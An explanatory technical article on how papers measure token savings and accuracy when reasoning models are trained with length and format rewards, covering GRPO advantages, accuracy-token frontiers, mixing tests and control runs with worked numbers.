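# Evaluating accuracy and token savings when reasoning models are trained with length and format rewards

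## Length and format rewards, and the claim that accuracy is unharmed

A reasoning model is a large language model that generates a long stretch of working before it gives a final answer. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one, and every token takes computing time, which costs money. A small reasoning model can easily use fifteen thousand tokens on a hard competition problem. Since early 2025, many research groups have trained such models with extra rewards for short answers or for answers in a fixed layout. The papers that propose these rewards usually report large token savings with little or no loss of accuracy. How reliable these results are depends on how each paper measured token use and accuracy.

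### Training against the group average

The training method behind most of this work is reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave the best-known account of it. For each training question the current model generates a group of 16 responses. A program grades them: in mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs the response against test cases. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then gives each response an advantage,

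A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Nobody grades the working itself. DeepSeek-AI's first model of this kind went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and its responses grew steadily longer during training although the reward did not depend on length. Length penalties are an attempt to undo some of that growth.

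The advantage a correct response gets depends on the other responses in its group. In the groups of five in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), a correct response has an advantage of +1.79 if the other four are wrong, but only +0.45 if three of the others are also correct. If all five have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. When the reward also depends on length, five correct responses can have different rewards, so the group can still affect the model.

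### The reward and its terms

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, fitted most of the published length rewards into one formula, a correctness term plus a weighted length term. With a format term added it becomes

R = C + λ·S + F.

C is the reward for a correct final answer. S depends on the length of the response, and F depends on its format. λ sets how much S counts and for which responses (often only the correct ones). S and F are both auxiliary rewards, meaning any terms a developer adds to C.

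A length penalty is an auxiliary reward that lowers the score of longer responses. A much-copied one comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*:

R = correct × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (length − mean length of the correct responses) / their standard deviation.

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) sets the strength of the length penalty. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any z to a value between 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the correct responses to the same question, so a long solution to a hard problem is compared only with other correct solutions to that problem. A correct response of average length gets a reward of 1 − α/2. A wrong response gets 0 at any length, and because α is below 1, every correct response gets more than 0.

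The truncation penalty is cruder because it gives zero reward to any response longer than a fixed target, even a correct one. Liu and colleagues applied a version of it by stopping generation at the target during training and grading unfinished responses as incorrect. A single target affects tests very unevenly. Over 75% of responses to AIME questions exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on the easier MATH-500. After training with that target, accuracy was 4.1 points lower on AIME and 2.1 points lower on MATH-500.

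A model receives a format reward for putting its reasoning or answer in a required form. DeepSeek-AI rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in a pair of tags, and gave this reward the same weight as the accuracy reward. It also required final answers to mathematics problems to appear in a specified place, such as a box, so that the grading program could find them. Liu and colleagues combined format and accuracy in one reward: +1 for a correct response, −0.5 for an incorrect one and −1 for one in an invalid format. Since the grader can mark an answer only if it finds it, a format reward can raise the measured score even when the model gets no more answers right.

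### A worked group of four

This example applies Arora and Zanette's penalty, with α = 0.4, to two questions. Three of four responses to the first question are correct. The second question is easier, and all four responses are correct. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the advantage here is just the reward minus the group mean.

| Response | Tokens | First question: reward | Advantage | Easier question: reward | Advantage |
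|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.91 | +0.31 | 0.92 | +0.12 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 3,000 | 0.69 | +0.09 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| D | 2,000 | 0 (wrong) | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |

Without the length penalty, A, B and C would each score 0.25 above the mean on the first question. With it, A is reinforced more than three times as strongly as C, though both are equally correct. On the easier question, the group would have had no effect on training without the penalty. The penalty makes the rewards differ by length alone, and the update makes C less probable.

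Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, magnifies this. On the easier question, A and C would then have advantages of +1.41 and −1.41 for any α, because α scales the differences and the standard deviation equally. Arora and Zanette spotted the problem and left the division out. When they put it back in a run with α at only 0.05, responses quickly got shorter and training accuracy dropped sharply.

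How often a correct response gets a negative advantage depends on the strength of the penalty and on how many responses in the group are correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, regard this sign change as the root cause of the accuracy loss from length penalties. In their example, three of six responses are correct, and the penalty lowers the advantage of the longest correct one from +1 to −0.17. But the example is extreme, because its rewards are what Arora and Zanette's formula gives at α = 1, just outside the permitted range. At α = 0.4, the largest value Arora and Zanette tried, the same response stays well above the group mean.

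On easy questions the sign change needs no such extreme setting. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, a one-person report on a small language model called Logos, proved the condition for a simpler penalty, which takes a deduction d from every correct response that counts as long. All the long correct responses have negative advantages exactly when

p > (1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − q)),

where p is the share of the group that is correct and q the share of correct responses that count as short. If half of them do and d is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, or 11 correct responses out of 16. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) treats the problem as unavoidable when, say, 15 of 16 responses are correct: advantages within a group sum to zero, so some correct response has to take the negative ones.

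### From easy questions to hard ones

Arora and Zanette prove that their length penalty leaves accuracy intact in an idealised setting, where every question has some correct response and the model can learn a separate distribution of responses for each question. The second assumption doesn't hold for real networks. One set of weights serves all questions, so training that makes rambling answers to easy questions less probable also changes the responses to hard ones. In the same paper, the average number of backtracking steps per response on MATH-500 fell from 19.1 to 6.4 at α = 0.4, and the number of verification steps fell from 4.6 to 1.2. Some of that drop follows from shorter text, but steps that are unnecessary on an easy problem may be how the model recovers from a mistake on a hard one.

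One stage of Vollmer's training run rewarded brevity on a pool of prompts in which 75.3% were formatting and tool-calling tasks, which a few hundred tokens can solve, and none were science. Partway through, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had fallen from 52.0% to 43.4%, with responses 5.2 times shorter. Accuracy on AIME had fallen from 60% to 40%. Over the same steps, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 71.1% to 84.5% while responses got much shorter, so testing on IFEval alone would have missed the losses. Vollmer attributes the losses to the mix of prompts, which is plausible, but this was one run of one model, and no second run tested the explanation with a better mix. *When2Think* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different auxiliary reward, a bonus for answering without any working. Larger bonuses tended to go with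 lower validation accuracy.

Shorter outputs are not always less accurate, however. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained families of models that differed only in the method and strength of length control. In many of their settings, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best length-penalised version scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 at about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% at over 12,000. A claim that training saves tokens without reducing accuracy may well be true for a given model and penalty strength, but it has to be measured each time.

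### The tests and how they are scored

A handful of tests recur in these papers, as the tables in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) show. The last two columns below give the accuracy and average response length that Liu and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that many of the papers train further. These figures roughly indicate how difficult each test is.

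| Test | Contents | Questions | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | – | – |
| MATH-500 | High-school competition problems, a sample from a larger set | 500 | 83.9% | 5,042 |
| AMC 2023 | US high-school competition, the round before AIME | usually 40 | 71.6% | 8,202 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | about 675 in the usual English, text-only mathematics subset | 43.3% | 11,510 |
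| AIME | US invitational competition, whole-number answers from 0 to 999 | 30 a year | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, extended with each release | from 400 at first to over 1,000; many papers use a recent slice | – | – |

GSM8K is the easiest of the six, and LiveCodeBench is one of the harder ones. When Vollmer ran the small model Qwen3 4B on several tests under identical conditions, it scored 88.0% on MATH-500, 53.8% on AIME 2025 and 34.3% on LiveCodeBench. The tests also become easier as models improve. The best small model in that comparison, Gemma 4 12B, scored 94.2% on MATH-500 and 79.2% on AIME 2025.

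Reasoning models generate their responses with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Evaluators therefore often sample k responses per question and use one of two scores. If c is the number of correct responses among the k, then

mean@k = the average of c/k over all questions,

pass@k = the share of questions for which c is at least 1.

Mean@k estimates how often a single response will be correct. Pass@k measures the share of questions the model solves at least once in k attempts, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two questions and k is 4. Before reinforcement learning, the model answers the first question correctly in 2 of 4 attempts and the second in 1 of 4, so mean@4 is 37.5% and pass@4 is 100%. After reinforcement learning with a length penalty, it gets 4 of 4 on the first and 0 of 4 on the second,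 so mean@4 rises to 50% and pass@4 falls to 50%.

Papers use different names for mean@k, the mean score over k responses. Arora and Zanette call it "pass rate@k" and set k to 1 on GSM8K, 3 on MATH-500 and 10 on AIME, because AIME has so few questions. Vollmer calls the mean over eight responses "avg@8". Mean@k and pass@k are equal when k is 1, and many papers call a mean over several responses "pass@1".

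### "Fewer tokens at equal accuracy"

Papers typically claim a large cut in tokens with a small loss of accuracy. Arora and Zanette report that a 7-billion-parameter model used half the tokens with less than a 5% reduction in accuracy, and Li and colleagues report responses 77% shorter on GSM8K with a 1.1% loss. Some papers even claim that accuracy improves. Liu and colleagues, for example, report a gain of 6.1 points on AIME 2024 with 63% fewer tokens.

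The reported change in accuracy is less stable than the reported token saving. In the first version of their paper, Arora and Zanette reported that a 16% saving on AIME 2024 came with slightly higher accuracy. In the revised version, three months later, the same saving came with a drop of 3.3 points, equivalent to one question on the 30-question test.

Before anyone can write that accuracy held, an evaluator has to settle:

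1. how to set accuracy against tokens, as one point for one trained model or as a range of penalty strengths that traces the accuracy-token frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both;
2. what to compare the trained model with, the starting model or a control run (the same training with the auxiliary reward removed and everything else unchanged);
3. whether to report accuracy and length separately or merge them into one score;
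4. the token limit, which is the largest number of tokens the model may generate per question during the test;
5. whether to average over easy and hard questions or report them apart;
6. how many responses to sample per question, and how big a drop still counts as no loss;
7. which answer extractor to use, that is, the program that finds the final answer in a response, and how it should treat a correct answer in the wrong format;
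8. which held-out benchmarks to include, meaning tests whose questions played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint, and whether any of them lie outside mathematics.

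## Plotting accuracy against tokens

A length penalty that halves the tokens and lowers accuracy by two percentage points may be no better than lowering the token limit or switching to a smaller model, which also save tokens but reduce accuracy. Many papers therefore plot their models with average tokens per response on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The best results are towards the top left.

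### From points to a frontier

Building an accuracy-token frontier, which many papers call a Pareto frontier, takes four steps:

1. Train a model at each of several penalty strengths, or run one model at several token limits.
2. Test every version on the same questions, and record its accuracy and its average number of tokens.
3. Plot one point per version.
4. Remove every point that another point beats on both axes. If two points tie on one axis, the point that is better on the other axis wins.

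The table applies these steps to Arora and Zanette's results on AIME 2024 at different penalty strengths α. The starting model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Version | Tokens | Accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15,476 | 32.0% | yes |
| α = 0 (no penalty) | 11,083 | 28.7% | no |
| α = 0.05 | 9,196 | 29.1% | yes |
| α = 0.1 | 10,552 | 29.0% | no |
| α = 0.2 | 9,459 | 31.6% | yes |
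| α = 0.4 | 6,945 | 24.6% | yes |

The α = 0.2 setting beats both settings that drop out of the frontier. It also looks like the best choice overall, since it saves 39% of the tokens and loses only 0.4 points of accuracy. But its accuracy has an error bar of ±3.7 points over three training runs. In the first version of the paper, which did not average over several runs, α = 0.1 was on the frontier with 32.0% accuracy and α = 0.2 dropped out with 28.3%. A test with 30 questions is too small to settle which of these settings belong on the frontier.

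Step 4 also tends to keep versions that scored above their true accuracy by luck, because it removes the points they beat. A frontier drawn through many noisy points is therefore a little too high. A method tested at ten settings has more chances at a lucky score than a rival tested at one.

### A sweep averaged over five tests

The AIME figures are part of a larger sweep. Arora and Zanette trained a 1.5-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model at five values of α from 0 to 0.4, repeating each run with three random seeds. They tested the models on AIME 2024, MATH-500, GSM8K, and two test sets from outside mathematics, CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) and Logical Deduction (ordering puzzles). Their main plot has one point for each α, which combines all five tests and all three seeds. Both axes are relative to the starting model, so a point at 0.5 tokens and 0.95 accuracy means the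 trained model used half as many tokens and kept 95% of the accuracy.

The plot makes the trend easy to see. As α rises, the models generally use fewer tokens and get fewer answers right. The results for the separate tests are less uniform, as these figures for α = 0.2 show:

| Test | 1.5B: accuracy before → after | 1.5B: tokens saved | 7B: accuracy before → after | 7B: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
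| AIME 2024 | 32.0% → 31.6% | 39% | 56.3% → 52.3% | 27% |
| MATH-500 | 83.3% → 79.0% | 60% | 93.2% → 89.1% | 48% |
| GSM8K | 79.7% → 78.4% | 57% | 92.0% → 87.2% | 83% |
| CommonSenseQA | 47.7% → 46.0% | 42% | 67.0% → 66.4% | 36% |
| Logical Deduction | 45.0% → 31.4% | 71% | 82.6% → 80.3% | 48% |

The 1.5B model lost 13.6 points on Logical Deduction, almost a third of its accuracy there, but at most 4.3 points on any other test. Averaged over the five tests, it kept 92% of its accuracy. A reader who saw only that average would expect a mild loss on every test.

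Averaging percentages also inflates the token saving. For the 7B model, the five savings in the table average 48%, with 4% of the accuracy lost, which is close to the paper's headline figures. But the 83% saved on GSM8K is only about 1,300 tokens per response, while the 27% saved on AIME is about 3,400. With equal numbers of questions from the five tests, total tokens would fall by 38%.

Normalised accuracy can make a loss on an easy test look small. On GSM8K, the 7B model kept 95% of its accuracy, but its share of wrong answers rose by 60%, from 8.0% to 12.8%.

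Finally, plotting a single point per α hides how much the training runs differ in both accuracy and length. When Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5B model without a penalty, its accuracy on Logical Deduction was 39.0% ± 9.2 points, at 6,212 ± 1,793 tokens. A plot of such results needs error bars on both axes.

### One setting per method

Sweeping one penalty over five strengths, with two models and three seeds, takes 30 training runs, so many papers that compare several methods plot only one point for each. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) proposes a penalty that adapts to the difficulty of the question. Its developers lacked the resources to retrain the rival methods, so they downloaded models that other groups had released. These were all the same size, but the groups had trained them on somewhat different data, with different hyperparameters and for different numbers of steps. They plotted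 Arora and Zanette's method only at α = 0.2, because the original paper reported a good token saving there without too much loss of accuracy. If one point in such a plot lies above another, the reason could be the penalty, its strength or the training data. Nohara and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training all their models themselves.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Compression Regularization* that changing the strength of a length penalty can shift the whole curve of accuracy against tokens, rather than only move a model along it. A result at one strength is therefore not enough to place the curve. They trained models with two common length penalties, one that compares a response with a fixed length and one that compares it with the other responses in its group, using penalty weights of λ = 0.5, 1 and 2 for each. They tested the models at successive stages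 of training on three held-out competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a university-run contest for high-school students. Responses get shorter as training goes on, so each λ gives a curve instead of a point.

With a larger λ, the responses shortened in fewer steps, but the curve was lower because the model lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. So a good result at λ = 0.5 doesn't show that the method will preserve accuracy when a developer raises λ to get much shorter responses. Conversely, testing a rival method only at λ = 2 can make it look worse than necessary, since a smaller λ and more training might have reached the same length with less loss of accuracy.

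Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by a change during training. Early on, the shorter responses in a group were more likely to be correct than the longer ones, so favouring them did little harm. This advantage faded as training continued, but the penalty still favoured shorter responses. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, instead attribute the loss of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to the penalty itself. The λ experiment is also limited, as it covers only three values and is used to motivate a new method that has no length penalty. The main comparison with that method includes the fixed-length penalty only at λ = 0.5, the mildest of the three, even though the paper's own experiment shows that one setting is not enough.

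### The mixing test

A point on the frontier can still be a worse choice than a random mix of two other models. Suppose model A has 60% accuracy at 10,000 tokens, model B has 40% at 2,000 tokens, and a new method reaches 49% at 6,000 tokens. The new method is on the frontier because A uses more tokens and B is less accurate. But if a coin flip decides whether each question goes to A or B, the average accuracy is (60 + 40)/2 = 50% and the average length is (10,000 + 2,000)/2 = 6,000 tokens. The mix is one percentage point more accurate than the new method at the same length, and it requires no further training.

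The same works for any split. If a share p of the questions goes to A and the rest to B, then

accuracy = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₂ and tokens = p·t₁ + (1 − p)·t₂,

where a₁ and t₁ are the accuracy and average tokens of A, and a₂ and t₂ are those of B. As p goes from 0 to 1, the mix moves along the straight line from B to A. To test a method that uses t tokens, set p = (t − t₂)/(t₁ − t₂) and see whether the method's accuracy is above the line. Joining the points that no mix can beat gives the upper hull, which looks like a string stretched tightly over the top of the plot.

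In Arora and Zanette's AIME results, for example, the version with α = 0.05 is on the frontier in the first table, at 29.1% accuracy and 9,196 tokens. Sending 90% of the questions to the α = 0.2 version and 10% to the α = 0.4 version would give about 30.9% at the same length. The error bars are too wide for this to prove that α = 0.05 is a poor choice, but its place on the frontier isn't a reason to choose it.

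The difference can be much larger. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, which averages seven mathematics tests, the fixed-length penalty took Qwen3-4B to 66.3% at 4,712 tokens, while their own method reached 71.3% at 4,716. Under a strict reading of step 4, their method doesn't beat the penalty, because it uses four more tokens. But if one question in 350 went to the competing methods with the shortest answers in the table, the average would drop to 4,712 tokens and accuracy would still be 71.3%, so the penalty is five points below the hull. The result depends on the starting model. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same penalty used 13% fewer tokens than their method and was only 0.05 points less accurate.

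The mixing test assumes that someone is willing to run two models and cares only about averages. A company that must keep every response under 7,000 tokens can't use the coin flip, because half of its responses would average 10,000 tokens. For such a company, the method with 49% accuracy may be better.

### Length controls that need no reward

The hull becomes a stricter test when it includes ways of changing a model's response length that take little compute. *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) used it to measure how much of the gain from reinforcement learning is due to longer responses. The training rewarded only correct answers, and it made responses longer. Length penalties make responses shorter, but in both cases accuracy and length change together, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate them.

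They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with its thinking mode switched off. Before training, it solved 45.5% of a set of competition problems with an average of 585 tokens. After 100 steps, it solved 75.1% with 2,514 tokens. To see what length alone could do, they changed the length of the untrained model's responses in three ways that involve no reward:

- switching the thinking mode on through the prompt template;
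- cutting responses off at a limit;
- steering, which here means shifting the model's weights along one direction that makes its responses longer or shorter.

Lin and colleagues found the steering direction from the model's own responses, without using correct answers. Steering the responses to 2,438 tokens, about the trained model's length, raised accuracy to 59.6%. This achieved almost half of the trained model's 29.6-point gain without reinforcement learning. Steering twice as far lengthened the responses to 6,365 tokens, with 60% of them hitting the limit, and reduced accuracy to 36.7%.

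Lin and colleagues then drew the upper hull of all three controls. They steered the trained model too, to make its responses shorter or longer, and compared it with the hull at equal lengths.

| Length of comparison | Trained model's lead over the hull |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 7.3 to 13.9 points |
| 1,500 tokens | 10.5 to 13.9 points |
| 2,500 tokens | 8.4 to 10.0 points |

At about 2,500 tokens, the trained model is 29.6 points above the model it started from and 15.5 points above the best steered version, but at most 10 points above the full hull. Adding controls can raise the hull but not lower it, so the lead over the hull depends on which controls the evaluators included. The result also comes from one small model and one set of problems. Still, the lead is large at every length they tested, which is good evidence that the training did more than lengthen the responses.

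A length penalty should pass the same test, and the cheapest control to include is a lower token limit for the starting model. Arora and Zanette ran this comparison. In their combined plot, cutting off the starting model's responses does badly, because a limit of 16,000 tokens saves almost nothing on easy tests (on GSM8K it saves two tokens per response). On AIME, the picture for the 7B model is different:

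| 7B model on AIME 2024 | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, cut off at 8,000 | 6,814 | 39.0% |
| Starting model, cut off at 16,000 | 10,467 | 54.3% |
| α = 0 | 11,800 | 54.1% |
| α = 0.05 | 11,328 | 51.8% |
| α = 0.1 | 10,802 | 53.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 9,410 | 52.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 8,798 | 49.9% |

Cutting the starting model off at 16,000 tokens gives higher accuracy with fewer tokens than the first three trained versions. The versions trained with stronger penalties, α = 0.2 and α = 0.4, do better. A mix of the two cut-offs would score 49.9% at the length of the α = 0.2 version and 47.3% at the length of the α = 0.4 version, and each trained version scores about two and a half points higher than the mix.

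Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. In the first version of the paper, the starting model scored 50.0% when cut off at 16,000 tokens and did not beat any of the trained versions. On this test, it is unclear whether training with a mild penalty saved more tokens than a lower limit would have, and the combined plot does not show this uncertainty.

### Tokens, money and waiting time

When all the points come from one model trained with different reward strengths, token counts are a reasonable measure of price and computing time, because the price per token is the same for every point and the computing time per token is roughly the same. Both differ when the plot contains different models.

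Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, use a single token axis to compare small models they trained for brevity with large open models and commercial models accessed through an API. On four mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with their method averages 68.3% with 2,313 tokens, while Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro averages 54.4% with 1,586. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their method can outperform strong flagship models at matched reasoning lengths.

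The models' response lengths do not match very well. On AIME, two of the open models in the table average exactly 2,048 tokens and get every question wrong, as expected if a 2,048-token limit had cut off all their responses. Gemini-3.1-Pro averages 2,020 tokens with 10% accuracy. The trained Qwen model had a limit of 8,192 tokens and used 3,276. Models that normally reason at length do very badly when they are stopped partway, so their scores here are a poor measure of what they can do.

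Even with equal limits, token counts from different models are not directly comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently and need different amounts of computation per token. That computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. One of the open models in the table has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and averages 1,843 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Zeng and colleagues' other variant averages 1,476 tokens, 20% fewer, but all of its parameters are active. Multiplying tokens by active parameters gives about 5.5 trillion for the large model and 11.8 trillion for the trained one, so by this measure the trained model uses about twice as much computation.

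Money can change the order again. The cost of a question is

cost = prompt tokens × input price + response tokens × output price.

If one model needs 2,000 response tokens at $10 per million and another needs 6,000 at $1 per million, the responses cost 2 cents and 0.6 cents, so the model with the longer responses is much cheaper. The prompt also adds to the cost. With a prompt of 20,000 tokens at a fifth of the output price, halving a response from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 lowers the total cost by only a quarter. But prices include the seller's profit margin and change over time, so a plot in dollars goes out of date faster than one in tokens.

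Waiting time grows with the length of a response because the model generates its tokens in sequence, but separate responses can run in parallel. Sampling eight responses and taking the most common answer costs about eight times as much as sampling one, though the user waits only for the slowest of the eight. A penalty that shortens the average response but leaves a few very long ones can save a good deal of money without shortening the longest waits.

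Average length can also be a misleading measure of the compute a single model uses. Arora and Zanette point out that the compute needed for attention, the operation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. In the coin-flip example, responses of 10,000 and 2,000 tokens have the same average length as two responses of 6,000, but the average of their squares is 52 million rather than 36 million, so attention takes 44% more compute. The coin flip's 50% accuracy may therefore take more compute than the new method's 49%, even though both average 6,000 tokens.

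### Frontiers built with the answer key

The hull of known methods shows whether a new method is better than existing ones, but not how much improvement is still possible. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* by working out what an oracle could achieve if it were given the model's accuracy at each possible stopping point in advance.

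They took six reasoning models and four groups of tests (AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench), and had each model work through every question 16 times. They divided each stretch of reasoning into steps of about 256 tokens. After every step they stopped the model, made it answer 16 times from what it had written so far, and recorded the share of correct answers. This produces a curve of accuracy against tokens for every attempt at every question. The frontier for a budget of B tokens is then

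F(B) = the highest average accuracy of any set of stopping points that uses at most B tokens on average.

Guan and colleagues calculated it for three kinds of oracle. A routing oracle chooses full thinking or no thinking for each question. A budget oracle sets a token limit for each question. An early-exit oracle picks the best stopping point for each attempt at a question.

A routing oracle can score higher than a coin flip while using the same number of tokens. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time whether or not it thinks, and a hard question 10% of the time without thinking and 70% with it. Thinking takes 6,000 tokens. If the model always thinks, it averages 80% accuracy at 6,000 tokens per question. If a coin flip decides whether it thinks, it averages 65% at 3,000 tokens. If an oracle has it think only about the hard question, it averages 80% at 3,000 tokens. The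 oracle's 15-point gain over the coin flip comes from knowing which question needs thinking.

The measured early-exit frontier was the highest and the routing frontier the lowest, as expected, because an oracle with more choices can always do at least as well. Guan and colleagues also tested one published method of each kind on their benchmark, OTBench, and all three were below the frontier for their kind. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below the peak. A larger share of tokens after the peak did not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak but accuracy dropped by only 1.83 points, while on GPQA Diamond the figures were 61.4% and 16.98 points. Much of the extra thinking on MATH-500 therefore had little effect on accuracy, so shortening it should be fairly safe.

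The measured drop in accuracy is probably too large, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose further thinking makes no difference, and the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 30 stopping points. With 16 answers per point, the highest measured accuracy will average about 75%, so accuracy will seem to fall by about 25 points by the end. The bias is largest for questions the model gets right about half the time, and there is none for questions it always or never gets right. This may partly explain why the drop is so small on MATH-500, where most answers are correct. The oracle frontiers are also built from the best measured stopping points, so they are likely to be somewhat too high.

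These frontiers describe the best ways of stopping a model whose reasoning is unchanged. They are a reference point for length penalties, but training with a length penalty changes the reasoning, so a trained model can in principle end up above the frontier of its starting model.

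## What the trained model is compared with

Almost every accuracy-token plot includes the starting model, and most papers measure their gains and savings against it. This comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to switch from the starting model, but it is the wrong one for judging an auxiliary reward. The trained model has also spent hundreds or thousands of steps learning from a reward for correct answers, which usually raises accuracy by itself.

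### How a gain can contain a loss

Suppose a model scores 30% on a test. A research group trains it with a correctness reward and a length penalty, and it then scores 44%, so the group reports a gain of 14 points. Another group repeats the training without the penalty, as a control run, and gets 50%. The reported change is the sum of two effects:

reported change = (control run − starting model) + (penalised run − control run) = 20 − 6 = 14 points.

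The penalty cost six points, and nobody could have worked that out from the 30% and the 44%.

Token savings can also be divided between the control run and the penalty. If responses average 15,000 tokens at the start, 9,000 after the control run and 5,000 with the penalty, the reported saving is 67%, but the penalty shortened responses by 44% relative to the control run. The control run's share can be large. Arora and Zanette's 1.5B model used 28% fewer tokens on AIME after training with no penalty (α = 0).

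Comparing with the starting model can also make a penalty look worse than it is. In the same experiment, the version with α = 0.2 scored 0.4 points below the starting model on AIME but 2.9 points above the control run, though the error bars are too wide to be sure of either difference.

### The control run for DOT

*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest combined gains in accuracy and token savings. Its method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), applies only to training questions for which all 32 responses in the group are correct. If a response is longer than the group's mean length plus three standard deviations, DOT cuts it off at that point and grades it again. The shortened response counts as wrong because it lacks a final answer. DOT cuts fewer than 0.5% of responses.

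With DOT, the 1.5B model went from 30.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2024 and used 67% fewer tokens. The paper does include a control run, but only in the ablation, where the researchers remove one part of the method at a time:

| 1.5B model | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AMC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 15,498 | 64.1% | 10,316 |
| Trained without DOT | 51.5% | 6,879 | 81.3% | 4,851 |
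| Trained with DOT | 52.2% | 5,151 | 80.6% | 3,140 |

On AIME, the control run, which was trained without DOT, achieved 21.5 points of the 22.2-point accuracy gain and 83% of the token saving. Adding DOT cut token use by 25% on AIME and 35% on AMC compared with the control run. Accuracy was roughly equal, at 0.7 points higher with DOT on AIME and 0.7 points lower on AMC. This is a good result for DOT, but much smaller than the headline figures. The control run covers only the smallest of the three model sizes and two of the four mathematics tests.

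### A token cap is also a length penalty

The control run for DOT has its own length penalty. Developers cap generation length during training to save computing time, and the cap works as a truncation penalty. Wu and colleagues kept the cap of about 8,000 tokens in their control run, so comparing DOT with that run measures the effect of DOT but not of the cap.

They also trained versions with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, which makes it possible to see what the tighter cap cost. These are the results on AIME 2024:

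| Model size | Starting model | DOT, 8,000 cap | DOT, 4,000 cap | 4,000 cap against starting model | 4,000 cap against 8,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0% | 52.2% | 43.1% | +13.1 | −9.1 |
| 7B | 55.1% | 62.6% | 54.8% | −0.3 | −7.8 |
| 32B | 72.4% | 73.2% | 65.3% | −7.1 | −7.9 |

The tighter cap lowered accuracy by eight or nine points at every model size. Compared with the starting model, the same cap appears to produce a large gain at 1.5B, no change at 7B and a large loss at 32B. These results differ because the rest of the training could still improve some models more than others. The 1.5B row resembles the invented case, and it is the basis for the claim in the paper's abstract that the method uses 78% fewer tokens on AIME while accuracy rises.

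Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, tested a token cap with no other length control. They used ordinary GRPO with a 4,000-token cap to train DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model that another group had already trained for correctness on the same problems. Over five mathematics tests, average length fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775, while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.6%. Two methods with explicit length control were applied to the same model under the same cap. ThinkPrune reached 53.4% accuracy at 4,004 tokens, and LAPO reached 53.3% at 4,127. Comparing ThinkPrune only with the starting model could therefore have led its developers to credit it with a 22% saving that the cap alone would have produced.

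The cap also made training discourage some correct reasoning. When Wang and colleagues cut off the starting model's responses at 4,000 tokens, about 29% of the correct ones failed, mostly because they had lost only the final answer or the last few steps, and GRPO discourages all the reasoning in a failed response. Accuracy became unstable and gradually declined during training, so the 53.6% comes from a favourable checkpoint. The researchers chose that checkpoint partly by its score on AIME 2024, and most of the average gain comes from that test.

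A capped control run is enough to judge a reward that developers add on top of the cap. Testing whether shortening itself reduces accuracy requires a control run with a cap that few responses reach. Nohara and colleagues set the cap at 16,000 tokens, which fewer than 10% of responses exceeded at the start of training, and trained all the runs in each comparison for the same number of steps. The control run of Qwen3-4B-Base scored well below the best penalised version on AIME 2024, but the control run of Qwen3-1.7B matched or slightly exceeded the best penalised versions.

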